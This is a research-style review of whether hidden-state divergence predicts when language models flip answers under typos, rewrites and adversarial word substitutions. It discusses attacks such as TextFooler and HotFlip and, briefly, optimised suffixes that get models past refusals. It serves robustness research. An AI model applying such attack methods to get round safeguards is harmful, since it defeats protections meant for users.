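$$\delta_b = (1 + q)\,\delta_a + r, \qquad \frac{\lVert \delta_b \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta_a \rVert^2} = (1+q)^2 + \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2}{\lVert \delta_a \rVert^2}$$

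The number $q$ measures stretching or shrinking along the original direction, and $r$ is the part the layers add at right angles to it. The growth depends on the length of $r$ but not on its direction.

In the example above, let the incoming difference be (0, 2), and let the layers leave it unchanged and add $r = (-2.5, 0)$. The result is (−2.5, 2), which flips the answer. With $r = (2.5, 0)$, the result is (2.5, 2), which raises the margin to 4.5. Both differences have length 3.2, and both have grown by a factor of 1.6. The proof establishes only that differences with the same size and growth can affect the answer differently. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens in a trained model.

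### From an earlier layer

In an earlier layer, an edit has usually changed the hidden states of several tokens, and the remaining layers can enlarge the difference. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the computation that leads from all the hidden states at layer $\ell$ to the final state at the answer position. A difference of length $D$ at layer $\ell$ then becomes at most $KD$, so the rival cannot win if

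$$D < \frac{m}{K\,\lVert w_y - w_j \rVert}$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves a similar result for entire classifiers. If $L$ is the Lipschitz constant from the input to the full set of scores, no input change shorter than $m/(\sqrt{2}\,L)$ alters the label. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ comes from the worst case, in which the change lowers the right answer's score and raises the rival's by the same amount.

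If $K$ were 1,000 in the example, the safe distance would fall from 2 to 0.002. For comparison, rotating a GPT-2 hidden state of length 56 by one degree moves it by about 1. $K$ must also hold throughout a region that contains both runs, and the available bounds on attention far exceed typical growth. Nearly every real edit will therefore exceed the guaranteed safe distance, including the many harmless ones.

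A large margin does not guarantee robustness if the Lipschitz constant is also large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed to have small constants, points out that an ordinary network can have a much larger margin than these networks, yet a much smaller change to its input can erase it. Multiplying a model's output weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger, but exactly the same edits flip its answers, so margins from different models are hard to compare.

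One can also give up the guarantee and estimate the new margin. If $g$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden state at layer $\ell$, the new margin is approximately $m + g \cdot \delta_\ell$, which accounts for both direction and margin. Hu and colleagues tried this halfway through Qwen3-32B, using the last token of reworded multiple-choice questions. The estimate almost never predicted that a wrong answer would score higher than the right one, and it ranked failures less well than the clean margin alone, with an AUC of 0.683 against 0.869. It treats a large change as if it were tiny, and it omits the information that later layers receive from the other tokens. Hu and colleagues reject only this approximation, not gradient methods in general.

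Much of a hidden-state difference in the middle layers may have no effect on the output. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates, using a linear approximation, that 86% to 94% of a random change in those layers lies in directions that don't affect the output. These percentages are shares of the change's squared length, so the part that does affect the output still has about 24% to 37% of the original length.

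### Small margins and long answers

Since the safe distance is proportional to the margin, flips should be most common when the margin is small. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) confirms this for small edits to French text. In all six models it tested, the quarter of correctly answered questions with the smallest margins had the highest flip rate.

*When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) found the same in models that process both images and text, and also shows why direction matters. Adding irrelevant text changed the margin between "yes" and "no" from $m_0$ to roughly $a m_0 + b$. If $a$ were 0.9 and $b$ were −0.9, the shift toward "no" would turn every "yes" with a margin below 1 into "no" and leave every "no" unchanged.

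Rounding errors allow a cleaner comparison than text edits because they disturb all inputs by similar amounts. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran TinyLlama-1.1B on the same 100 mathematics questions in two 16-bit number formats, always taking the most probable token. The outputs differed on 59 questions. The error accumulated over the model's 22 layers did not distinguish the steps where the token changed from those where it stayed the same, but the margin did. The median margin was about 0.00001 where the outputs separated and 5.9 at matched steps in runs that agreed. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), processing texts in batches changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, all with margins below 0.05. Typos and synonyms move some inputs far more than others, so distance is more likely to add information for those edits.

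A model that writes out its answer makes a comparison like this for every token. If each token changed independently at a rate of 62 in 32,640, a 200-token answer would have a 32% chance of containing at least one changed token. After the first changed token, the two runs continue different texts, and there is no longer a single margin to compare with the difference in their hidden states.

But a changed token is often harmless. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two programs had the same test outcome 97.6% of the time. On mathematics questions, changing the format affected whether the final answer was correct 19% of the time. The smallest margin in a long answer may be between two equivalent words, so it doesn't necessarily show where a changed token could affect whether the answer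 is correct.

### Measuring close to the output

We can tell exactly when a one-token answer flips by projecting the difference between the two runs' final hidden states onto $w_j - w_y$ and comparing the result with $m$. But this repeats the calculation the model uses to choose its answer, so it isn't a prediction.

Measures based on the logit lens have a milder form of this problem. *Fragile Reasoning* measures the first divergence layer, which must exist whenever a one-token answer flips, because the top token at the last layer is the answer. The informative results are how early that layer comes and whether inputs whose answers don't change also have one.

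Even the plain distance is partly circular as a predictor of failure, because changes within the safe distance cannot cause failure. If all questions had the same margin and edits moved the final state in random directions, failing inputs would still have a larger average distance than surviving ones. Such a gap near the output therefore reveals little about how the layers handled the edit. Labiosa and colleagues found that failing and surviving inputs differ mainly in late layers, but their result is less circular because they averaged over the tokens of a question and the model then had to write out a solution.

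An early measurement would also be more useful. Anyone who has already run both texts to the end can simply compare the answers.

### Edits that should change the answer

All of this assumes that the edit leaves the right answer unchanged. If the edit changes the right answer from $y$ to $j$, the model should change its answer too, and it fails if its hidden state moves too little or in the wrong direction. If the hidden state moves less than the safe distance, the model is certain to be wrong. A monitor that treated low divergence as a sign of safety would miss every such error.

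*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls these inputs obstinate adversarial examples. In one example, BERT correctly classifies two questions about the difference between analog and digital systems as duplicates. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" in one question reverses its meaning, but BERT still classifies the pair as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence.

They attacked BERT and RoBERTa on a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A synonym attack succeeds if the answer changes. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite and succeeds if the answer stays the same. The table gives the success rates.

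| Model | Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Normal | 37% | 57% |
| BERT | With random synonym swaps | 11% | 63% |
| BERT | Balanced | 26% | 34% |
| RoBERTa | Normal | 31% | 56% |
| RoBERTa | With random synonym swaps | 10% | 67% |
| RoBERTa | Balanced | 28% | 33% |

Training with synonym swaps made the models less likely to change their answers, both when the answer should stay the same and when it should change. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between distance and meaning, since an edit that reverses the right answer can be smaller than one that preserves it. Their balanced training moves the model's representation of a text closer to that of its synonym version and further from that of its antonym version. This lost some of the protection against synonym swaps but made antonym attacks much less successful.

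The antonym figures somewhat overstate the problem, because replacing a word with its opposite does not always change the right answer. Whether the weather is great or bad, "we should go out and have fun" still implies some outdoor activity. BERT and RoBERTa are small by current standards, so these rates may not apply to newer models.

### Whether word substitutions keep the meaning

Attacks can change the right answer by accident. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a film review in which TextFooler changed "surprisingly romantic ride" to "surprisingly sappy motorbike" and "riveting" to "baffling". BERT's label changed from positive to negative, which counted as a successful attack, though many readers would agree with the new label. Jin and colleagues, who developed TextFooler, give the example of a kid in a red hat who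 is running. It follows that "a kid is running" but not that "a girl is running", so a model is right to change its answer when "kid" is replaced with "girl".

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) examined four attacks on BERT and concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful ones did not preserve meaning. These percentages are extrapolated from crowd workers' ratings of single replacements, shown in a short stretch of text. The workers rated whether the meaning was preserved on a scale from 1 to 7. For TextFooler, 24% of the replacements had an average rating of at least 5 ("somewhat agree").

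Hauser and colleagues count an attack as valid only if every replacement in it passes, and they treat the replacements as independent. An attack with two replacements therefore has a $0.24^2$, or about 6%, chance of being valid, and one with three has a chance of about 1%. Averaged over the actual numbers of replacements, the chance is about 4%.

They consider this estimate generous, because several acceptable replacements together can still distort a text. But acceptable replacements may cluster in texts whose words have close synonyms, which would make the estimate too low. If every attack replaced the same number of words, perfect clustering would raise the valid share to 24%, so most TextFooler attacks would still fail by this standard.

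However, an adversarial failure requires only that the right answer stays the same, and a review can lose some of its meaning and remain positive. An independent study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), asked 378 people to label original and attacked reviews as positive or negative. It tested nine attacks, including the same four.

| Attack | Single replacements that preserve meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Meaning preserved, from 1 to 4 (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Attacked texts that people label correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
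|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 2.47 | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 2.09 | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 2.07 | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 1.70 | 55.4% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, and both find that much of the meaning is lost. But people labelled most of the texts correctly, except those from BAE, where they did little better than guessing. Across all nine attacks, they were right 71.9% of the time, compared with 88.8% for the original reviews. This drop implies that about 44% of the edits spoiled the sentiment if such edits leave readers guessing, or about 22% if they reverse it. For TextFooler, the same calculation gives 4% to 7%, and the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant.

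That fits Jin and colleagues' check, in which human labels for the original and attacked texts agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs. So the claim that almost no attacks are valid holds if an attack must strictly preserve meaning, but not if it only has to preserve the correct label, at least in sentiment analysis. People don't necessarily preserve the label better than algorithms do. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) found that only 58% of the human-written edits that changed the classifier's prediction kept the original sentiment.

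The TextFooler attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20% when Morris and colleagues added a grammar check and tightened its similarity limits until human judges agreed that the meaning was preserved.

The choice of words also affects divergence. In news stories, Hauser and colleagues found that the words TextFooler removed had appeared a median of 736 times in BERT's fine-tuning data, while the words it inserted had appeared 18 times. Of the removed words, 67% were most typical of the story's true topic, compared with 25% of the inserted words, the rate expected by chance with four topics. Rare words move the embeddings further than common ones, and these replacements also remove evidence for the right label. A large divergence after such an edit can be a correct response to a change in meaning, even when the benchmark counts the new prediction as an error.

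Experiments that relate divergence to failure therefore need someone to check the correct answer after each edit. This includes edits that add random noise, since a typo that turns 15 into 75 can change the answer to a mathematics problem. For one of their datasets, Hu and colleagues had an AI system screen 746 rewritten questions. It rejected 18 for changing the meaning, marked 11 as uncertain and approved 707, though the researchers caution that the approved questions may not all be equivalent to the originals.

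## How well divergence predicts failure in practice

Nearly every real edit moves the hidden states further than the safe distance, so only experiments can show whether larger divergence comes with more failures. On average, edits chosen by an attack move hidden states more than random edits do. Within one model, however, the hidden states diverge only a little more on inputs where the model fails than on inputs where it doesn't, and a model whose hidden states diverge more than another's can fail less often.

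### Chosen and random tokens at the same positions

Chan and colleagues used a HotFlip-style attack to replace tokens in Wikipedia passages, keeping a replacement only if it raised the negative log-likelihood of the edited passage. As a control, they put random tokens only at the positions where the attack had kept a replacement. Each cell in the table gives the average for the attack's tokens, then the average for the random ones.

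| Model | Negative log-likelihood, 5% of tokens | Negative log-likelihood, 30% | Output change, 5% | Output change, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.38 / 4.81 | 11.03 / 8.52 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.57 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 5.07 / 4.54 | 9.87 / 8.41 | 0.25 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 Large | 5.03 / 4.38 | 10.68 / 8.35 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| GPT-2 XL | 4.89 / 4.29 | 10.34 / 8.29 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.58 |
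| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.81 / 4.22 | 10.09 / 8.87 | 0.26 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.48 / 3.92 | 9.80 / 8.61 | 0.24 / 0.18 | 0.62 / 0.57 |

The chosen tokens did more damage than random tokens in every model, at both rates and on both measures. They also disturbed the hidden states more, with lower CKA between the clean and edited runs and a larger rise in estimated intrinsic dimension. Chan and colleagues compared hidden states only in the smallest GPT-2 at a rate of 30%, so the results for the other five models cover only outputs.

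The gap in negative log-likelihood probably overstates the harm to the model's predictions. The attack maximizes the negative log-likelihood of the whole edited passage, including the new tokens, so it can succeed by inserting tokens that are extremely unlikely in context. In GPT-2 at 30%, the gap of 2.51 would arise if the natural-log probability of each inserted token were about 8.4 lower than that of a random one ($2.51/0.3$), with every other prediction unchanged. Output change avoids this problem because it compares the text the model writes after the passage. The gap in output change is 0.06 to 0.08 at the lower rate and 0.03 to 0.07 at the higher one, where random tokens already change more than half of the continuation.

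Most of the attack's strength seems to come from trying out many candidate tokens. When it tried only the gradient's top-ranked token at each position, GPT-2's negative log-likelihood at 30% was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. With a shortlist of 100 tokens per position, it was 11.65. The comparison is rough because the single-candidate attack rejects more replacements and so makes fewer edits. The result fits the earlier point that replacing a whole token is a large step for a straight-line estimate.

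On average, an attack that can insert any token moves both the hidden states and the output further than chance does, but this does not show that divergence predicts failure. The passages have no right answers, so no output change counts as a flip, and the averages do not show whether the passages with the lowest CKA also had the greatest output change. The attack also did not have to keep its edits small, unlike one that must preserve the meaning or escape detection.

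### Failing and surviving inputs

Labiosa and colleagues compared the questions that each model got wrong under noise with those it still got right. For each layer they calculated Cohen's $d$, the difference between two group averages in units of their standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean LRD of failing inputs} - \text{mean LRD of surviving inputs}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

In Phi-3.5, $d$ was near zero in layers 0 to 14 for most kinds of noise. The groups began to separate at layers 20 to 27, and $d$ peaked at layers 28 to 32, at about 0.4 to 0.6 for most kinds of noise and about 0.9 for homophones. In the other four models, the groups also separated mainly in deep layers, so LRD is related to the outcome only when the model has almost finished its computation.

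Even these modest values are uncertain. If about 150 of some 430 correctly answered questions fail, a $d$ of 0.5 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Picking the highest $d$ from more than thirty layers also tends to overstate the effect, because chance partly determines which layer ranks highest. Labiosa and colleagues conclude that LRD at the last layer predicts failure only weakly. In both Llama-3-8B and the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, last-layer LRD differed significantly between wrong and right answers for four of the six kinds of noise.

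The high value for homophones may arise because the procedure finds no word to replace in some questions, which therefore have an LRD of zero and cannot fail. Suppose that 35 of 100 questions are like this, and that LRD in the other 65 has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, in arbitrary units. Even if 20 of the 65 fail at random, $d$ is about 0.8. LRD would then distinguish edited questions from unedited ones without predicting which edits do harm. Unedited questions may be common, given the unusual recovery rates for homophones.

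Question length could distort the result in the other direction. Averaging over tokens tends to lower the LRD of longer questions, and longer mathematics problems are probably harder. If so, some fragile questions have a low LRD because they are long, and comparing questions of equal length might give a larger $d$.

### Counting the layers where divergence rises

*Fragile Reasoning* tests more directly whether divergence predicts failure. It pairs 677 GSM8K problems with rewritten versions that should have the same answer. The rewrites change the characters' names in 341 pairs and the number format in 336, for example from "60%" to "60 percent". Mistral-7B answered the original correctly and the rewritten version wrongly on 45.1% of pairs, compared with 33.5% for Llama-3-8B and 28.8% for Qwen2.5-7B.

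One of its predictors is the first divergence layer, the first layer where a pair's top logit-lens tokens differ. In flipped pairs, this layer averaged 9.1 in Mistral, 13.0 in Llama-3 and 17.2 in Qwen. In the remaining pairs, it averaged 11.6, 14.7 and 19.5. The top tokens therefore often differ in the middle of the network even when the answer doesn't flip, and they first differ only about two layers later than in flipped pairs.

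The other predictor is new. The Cascading Amplification Index, or CAI, is the share of layer-to-layer steps after the first divergence layer at which the divergence rises:

$$\mathrm{CAI} = \frac{1}{L - \ell_0} \sum_{\ell=\ell_0}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\left[D_{\ell+1} > D_\ell\right]$$

Here $D_\ell$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two logit-lens predictions at layer $\ell$, $\ell_0$ is the first divergence layer, and $L$ is the number of layers. The bracket is 1 if the divergence rises at that step and 0 otherwise. A 32-layer model with $\ell_0 = 12$ has 20 steps, so if the divergence rises at 12 of them, the index is 0.6.

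The index ignores how much the divergence rises. A curve that rises slightly at every layer scores 1, while one that jumps once and then falls slightly at each later layer scores close to 0. But in Mistral, the average divergence of flipped pairs was about 1.7 times that of stable pairs at layer 4 and 9.9 times at the last layer. The last-layer ratio is partly circular, since the divergence is measured right at the output, and a few pairs with very large divergence could account for much of it.

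The average index was 0.616 for flipped pairs and 0.545 for stable ones in Mistral, 0.548 and 0.511 in Llama-3, and 0.500 and 0.472 in Qwen. The gap is one or two extra rising layers out of more than twenty in Mistral, and about a third of a layer out of eleven in Qwen. The AUCs in the table measure how well each predictor ranks flipped pairs above the rest.

| Model | Flips, new names | Flips, new number format | AUC of CAI | AUC of first divergence layer | AUC of the kind of edit |
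|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 0.679 | 0.579 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 0.593 | 0.540 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0.560 | 0.605 | 0.63 |

The last column does not come from the paper. It follows from the flip rates, and it is the AUC of a predictor that looks at no hidden states and simply ranks every number rewrite above every name change. In Mistral, 69% of the flipped pairs are number rewrites, compared with 33% of the others, which gives

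$$\mathrm{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{0.69 - 0.33}{2} = 0.68$$

This crude rule matches the index in Mistral and beats both hidden-state predictors in the other two models. If number rewrites also make the divergence rise at more layers, the index could predict failure only because it differs between name and number rewrites. It could equally carry information about individual questions. Separate AUCs for names and numbers would distinguish these explanations, but the paper reports only combined ones.

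The figures for the first divergence layer also conflict. Alongside each AUC, the paper gives an effect size $r$, which should equal $2 \times \mathrm{AUC} - 1$. This holds for all three CAI results and for Mistral's first divergence layer. But for Llama-3 and Qwen, $r$ is 0.451 and 0.395, which correspond to AUCs of about 0.73 and 0.70, not the reported 0.540 and 0.605. The two sets of figures can't describe the same pairs. If the higher ones are right, the first divergence layer predicts flips better than CAI in Llama-3 as well as in Qwen.

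There is also reason to doubt some of the flips. The paper's later experiments count 305 flipped pairs for Mistral, which means that the flip rates are shares of all 677 pairs, not just of those the model first answered correctly. The comparison group may therefore include questions that the model got wrong from the start. It also means that Mistral must have solved at least 63.1% of the number problems in their original form, whereas Labiosa and colleagues measured 59.6% on clean GSM8K for the next version of the same model. Unless these particular problems were unusually easy, nearly every correct answer must have flipped when "$5" became "5 dollars". That is hard to believe, and a fault in how the evaluation extracted or cut off answers could explain some of the flips.

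### What an effect of this size is worth

Cohen's $d$ and AUC describe the same kind of separation, and one can convert between them if the scores in both groups follow normal distributions with equal variance:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. A $d$ of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and the range of 0.4 to 0.6 in Phi-3.5 corresponds to 0.61 to 0.66. The two papers, with different measures, models and edits, thus arrive at similar strengths. Actual divergences are probably skewed, with many small values and a few large ones, so the conversion is only approximate.

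An AUC doesn't show directly how often a warning would be right. Suppose that 30% of inputs fail and that a monitor flags every input whose divergence lies above the midpoint between the two group averages. With $d = 0.5$, it flags 60% of the inputs that fail and 40% of those that survive. The share of flagged inputs that fail is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.60}{0.3 \times 0.60 + 0.7 \times 0.40} \approx 0.39$$

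| Cohen's $d$ | AUC | Flagged inputs that fail | Unflagged inputs that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 33% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 39% | 22% |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 47% | 17% |
| 2.0 | 0.92 | 69% | 7% |

At $d = 0.5$, a warning raises the estimated risk from 30% to 39%, and no warning lowers it to 22%. The monitor flags almost half of all inputs, and most of its warnings are false. If it flagged only the 5% of inputs with the highest divergence, a little more than half of its warnings would be correct, but it would catch only about 9% of the failures.

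When failures are rarer, a smaller share of flagged inputs fail. If 12% of inputs fail, which is close to the rate for Llama-3-8B under typos, only 17% of those flagged at the midpoint would fail. Differences this small can still help a researcher who compares averages over hundreds of questions, but they are of little use for deciding whether to trust one answer.

### Divergence against the model's own confidence

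Output confidence is a natural alternative to divergence for predicting failure, because a small margin on the clean text indicates that an answer is easy to overturn. Measuring it takes one run of the model and no edited text. In Hu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B, the clean margin ranked failures with an AUC of 0.869, far above the values for LRD or CAI. The models, questions and edits differ, so this comparison doesn't establish that confidence would predict failure better on the same data, but it does give divergence measures a strong baseline to beat.

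Neither Labiosa and colleagues nor *Fragile Reasoning* reports such a comparison, and neither chooses a layer or threshold on one set of questions and tests it on another. The lack of a separate test set matters less for CAI, which has no fitted weights, than for a $d$ taken from the best of many layers. A more useful test would check whether a predictor given both the margin and the divergence does better on new questions than one given the margin alone.

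*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* links the two quantities mathematically. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses a Taylor expansion to relate the hidden states of two prompts with the same meaning to the log-probability of the output. To first order, the change in log-probability is the dot product of a gradient $g$ and the hidden-state difference $\delta$, which gives

$$|\Delta \log p| \lesssim \lVert g \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert$$

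The paper reports that its upper bound correlates strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. But a bound of this kind multiplies the distance by the model's local sensitivity, and either factor could produce the correlation. The result therefore supports the product as a predictor of prompt sensitivity much more strongly than it supports distance alone.

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) makes a stricter comparison. It uses families of four physics problems that differ in one irrelevant detail, and a computer algebra system verified for each family that the detail cannot affect the answer. In one family, a question about an object's kinetic energy mentions the laboratory's floor area, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B answered all four versions correctly, but the log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.03 nats between the first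 version and the last, so the probability fell to about a third of its initial value.

Mishra and colleagues call a family sensitive if this drop reaches 0.5 nats in any version, so they are predicting a loss of confidence, which may not produce a wrong answer. Half of the 140 families were sensitive in Qwen. A linear classifier that used the hidden state at layer 18, averaged over the four versions, identified them with an AUC of 0.760 on families held out from training. A classifier that used the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, reached 0.727. Mishra and colleagues compared the two on the same resampled families and judged them comparable. A classifier that used only the words of the problem reached 0.651.

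Another classifier, trained on hidden states from layer 16, reached an AUC of 0.820 on 15 families that the researchers wrote after training it. Its AUC within a single kind of irrelevant detail was only 0.67 to 0.69. Much of the overall figure therefore came from distinguishing between kinds. CAI has the same problem with its two kinds of rewrite.

Both classifiers use the position of a hidden state, while divergence measures how far the state moves. The classifiers also have the advantage of learning from labelled examples which directions matter. If even the layer-18 classifier predicts failure only as well as the model's uncertainty does, a distance that weights all directions equally may well do worse, although Mishra and colleagues did not test one.

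### Comparing one model with another

Divergence does not reliably rank models by fragility. Under inserted characters, swapped characters and neighbouring-key typos, Llama-3-8B's LRD at the last layer is between four and five times as high as Phi-3.5's. But Labiosa and colleagues found that 87% to 90% of Llama-3-8B's correct answers survived these typos, compared with only 60% to 72% of Phi-3.5's, so Phi-3.5 lost roughly three times as large a share.

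Each model's survival rate is based on 200 questions that it had answered correctly, so the two sets of questions differ. Phi-3.5 solves more of the clean problems, 85.4% against 78.4%, so its set may include harder ones, but this can't explain the whole gap. Even if Phi-3.5 solved everything Llama-3 solves plus another 7% of the problems, and all of these extra answers failed, they would make up about 8% of its correct answers. Between 22% and 35% of the rest would still fail, compared with 10% to 13% for Llama-3.

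Raw LRD at the last layer ranks these two models in the wrong order. Labiosa and colleagues take the result to mean that LRD measures how severely a disturbance cascades through the network, not how often it causes errors. Alternatively, the two models' LRD values may be on different scales, in which case dividing each by that model's LRD for unrelated questions might rank them correctly. The choice of layer also matters, since Phi-3.5's divergence is high in the early layers and shrinks later.

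The results of *Fragile Reasoning*, by contrast, suggest that divergence does predict failure. Mistral has the highest flip rate, the highest average CAI and the earliest first divergence layer. Qwen is at the opposite end on all three, and Llama-3 is in between. But with only three models, a predictor unrelated to fragility would produce the right order one time in six.

The models' ranking also depends on the test. Qwen2.5-7B flipped less often than Llama-3-8B when names and number formats changed. In Mishra and colleagues' physics problems, however, Qwen2.5-7B was sensitive on 50.0% of the families, compared with 22.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3. One test counts wrong answers and the other counts drops in confidence, so their rankings can differ. A single divergence score per model could not match both rankings, so a score would at least have to be specific to the kind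 of edit and the kind of failure.

The effect of model size is another mismatch between divergence and failure. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama families, divergence builds up more towards the last layers in larger models. If this build-up made models fragile, larger models should lose more accuracy, but *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* found that they lost less in two newer families. At its higher level of French typos, missing accents and missing apostrophes, accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 0.7 in Qwen3-32B, and by 1.3 points in Gemma-3-4B and 0.6 in Gemma-3-27B. However, nobody has measured divergence and accuracy loss on the same series of models, and a ratio of late to early divergence doesn't measure its total size. Net accuracy loss also undercounts changed answers, because an edit occasionally turns a wrong answer into a right one.

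Outside researchers can measure the failures of the strongest commercial systems, but not their hidden-state divergence. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and spacing changes lower the accuracy of even the largest models it tested by several points. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and open-weight models lost comparable amounts of accuracy under these word-level edits. Without access to Claude's hidden states, nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its divergence is also comparable.

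### Optimised attacks

Most of this evidence concerns random noise or harmless rewrites. Few studies directly test whether divergence predicts adversarial failure using edits optimised by an attack. The HotFlip comparison measures divergence but has no correct answers to check the model's outputs against, and the studies that record whether an attack succeeded mostly measure something other than the distance between hidden states.

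Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, asked which texts are easiest to attack. They call a text attackable if TextFooler can change the model's label while keeping the edited text very close in meaning to the original, as measured by the attack's own encoders. They trained small neural networks to recognize such texts from the clean text's final embedding in BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. They then tested the predictions on new texts and a fourth model, ELECTRA, and compared them with a ranking of the texts by ELECTRA's own confidence.

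The table gives the results for texts that are attackable in all four models. The F1 score combines the share of flagged texts that are attackable with the share of attackable texts that the detector flags. It also depends on how many texts are attackable, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Attack and texts | Trained detector | ELECTRA's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, film reviews | 0.281 | 0.103 |
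| TextFooler, tweets | 0.435 | 0.299 |
| BAE, film reviews | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| BAE, tweets | 0.582 | 0.583 |

With TextFooler, the attack used in training, the hidden states contained information about vulnerability that confidence did not. This advantage disappeared with BAE, an attack the detector had not seen. The near-identical scores suggest that neither method had found anything useful, since flagging every film review would also give an F1 score of 0.555 if 38% of them were attackable.

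Which texts are easy targets depends partly on the attack. The rank correlation between the sizes of the smallest successful edits for TextFooler and BAE was between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model and the texts. Raina and Gales attribute this to the different replacements that each attack allows. A single synonym swap allowed by one attack can make the model fail on a text even when the other attack allows no such swap. No measurement on the clean text alone can capture this dependence on the attack.

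In their results, TextFooler with its standard limits changed the model's prediction on 76% to 85% of the correctly classified film reviews, depending on the model. At least one of four attacks succeeded on 96% to 98% of them. This leaves hardly any inputs that withstand every attack to compare with the failures, so the question becomes how small an edit is enough to make each input fail.

*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) studies attacks that append an optimised string of text to a request that a model should refuse. It finds that a string's success on models it was not optimised on correlates strongly with how far it shifts the hidden state away from a direction associated with refusal. Because this distance is measured along one known direction, the result supports the view that direction matters but does not show whether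 total divergence would predict success.

A direct test could use an existing attack, TextFooler, since many of the synonyms it tries and discards do not change the answer. Such a synonym can be compared with a successful one at the same position, with the rest of the text unchanged, which holds constant the question's difficulty, its length and its margin before the edit. If divergence predicts adversarial failure, the successful synonym should usually move the hidden states further than the discarded one, including in layers well before the output.

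## Where a failure is caused and where it can be repaired

A plot of divergence shows where two runs differ, but not which difference makes the answer wrong. To find out, researchers undo the difference at one layer and check whether the right answer comes back. A lasting repair may not work at the same layer, because it can't use the clean text.

### Activation patching

To study a flip with activation patching, researchers follow four steps:

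1. Run the model on the clean text and store the hidden states after every layer.
2. Run it on the perturbed text and confirm that the answer is wrong.
3. Run it on the perturbed text again, but after one chosen layer, replace the hidden states of some or all tokens with the stored clean ones. The remaining layers continue from there.
4. Check whether the right answer has returned, then repeat the procedure with the next layer.

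If the right answer returns, the clean states at that layer were sufficient to restore it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) contrasts this with the reverse procedure, which copies perturbed states into the clean run to test whether the clean states were necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two attention heads carry the same number to the last token, restoring either one may bring back the right answer, while damaging only one may leave the answer correct.

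The measure of success also matters. If a patch raises the right answer's score considerably without putting it first, the margin changes but the count of restored answers does not. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) finds that changing either the measure or the method of corrupting the text can change the conclusions drawn about a model.

### A ceiling and a floor

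To interpret a recovery rate, we need to know the highest rate the procedure could reach and how often it succeeds by chance. Labiosa and colleagues estimate the upper limit by patching all layers at once, and the chance rate by inserting random noise instead of clean states.

Replacing every hidden state in every layer would reproduce the clean run exactly, so the ceiling should be 100% on questions the model answers correctly without noise. It was 100% in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama-3-8B, but only 67% in Qwen2.5-7B and 60% in Gemma-2-9B. In Mistral-7B it varied between configurations and never exceeded 65%. In the last three models, the procedure failed to carry over much of the clean run. A likely reason is that some typos change the number of tokens.

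Labiosa and colleagues treat a model's patching results as confirmed only if the ceiling reaches 80%. Phi-3.5 passes with 50 pairs of questions and Llama-3-8B with 100. Qwen2.5-14B also passes, with a ceiling of 85.0%, but random noise restored the right answer 20.5% of the time (the floor). This suggests that some wrong answers are so close to being right that almost any disturbance can correct them.

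### Which tokens the patch covers

Suppose a model answers with a single token. If the patch covers every token of the question, everything after the patched layer is identical to the clean run. Patching any layer then restores the right answer, so the experiment cannot distinguish between layers.

Patching only the last token makes late layers look important, because that token's hidden state contains little information from the question in early layers and a nearly finished answer in late ones. Patching only the edited word makes early layers look important instead, because a late patch repairs that word only after the edit has affected later tokens.

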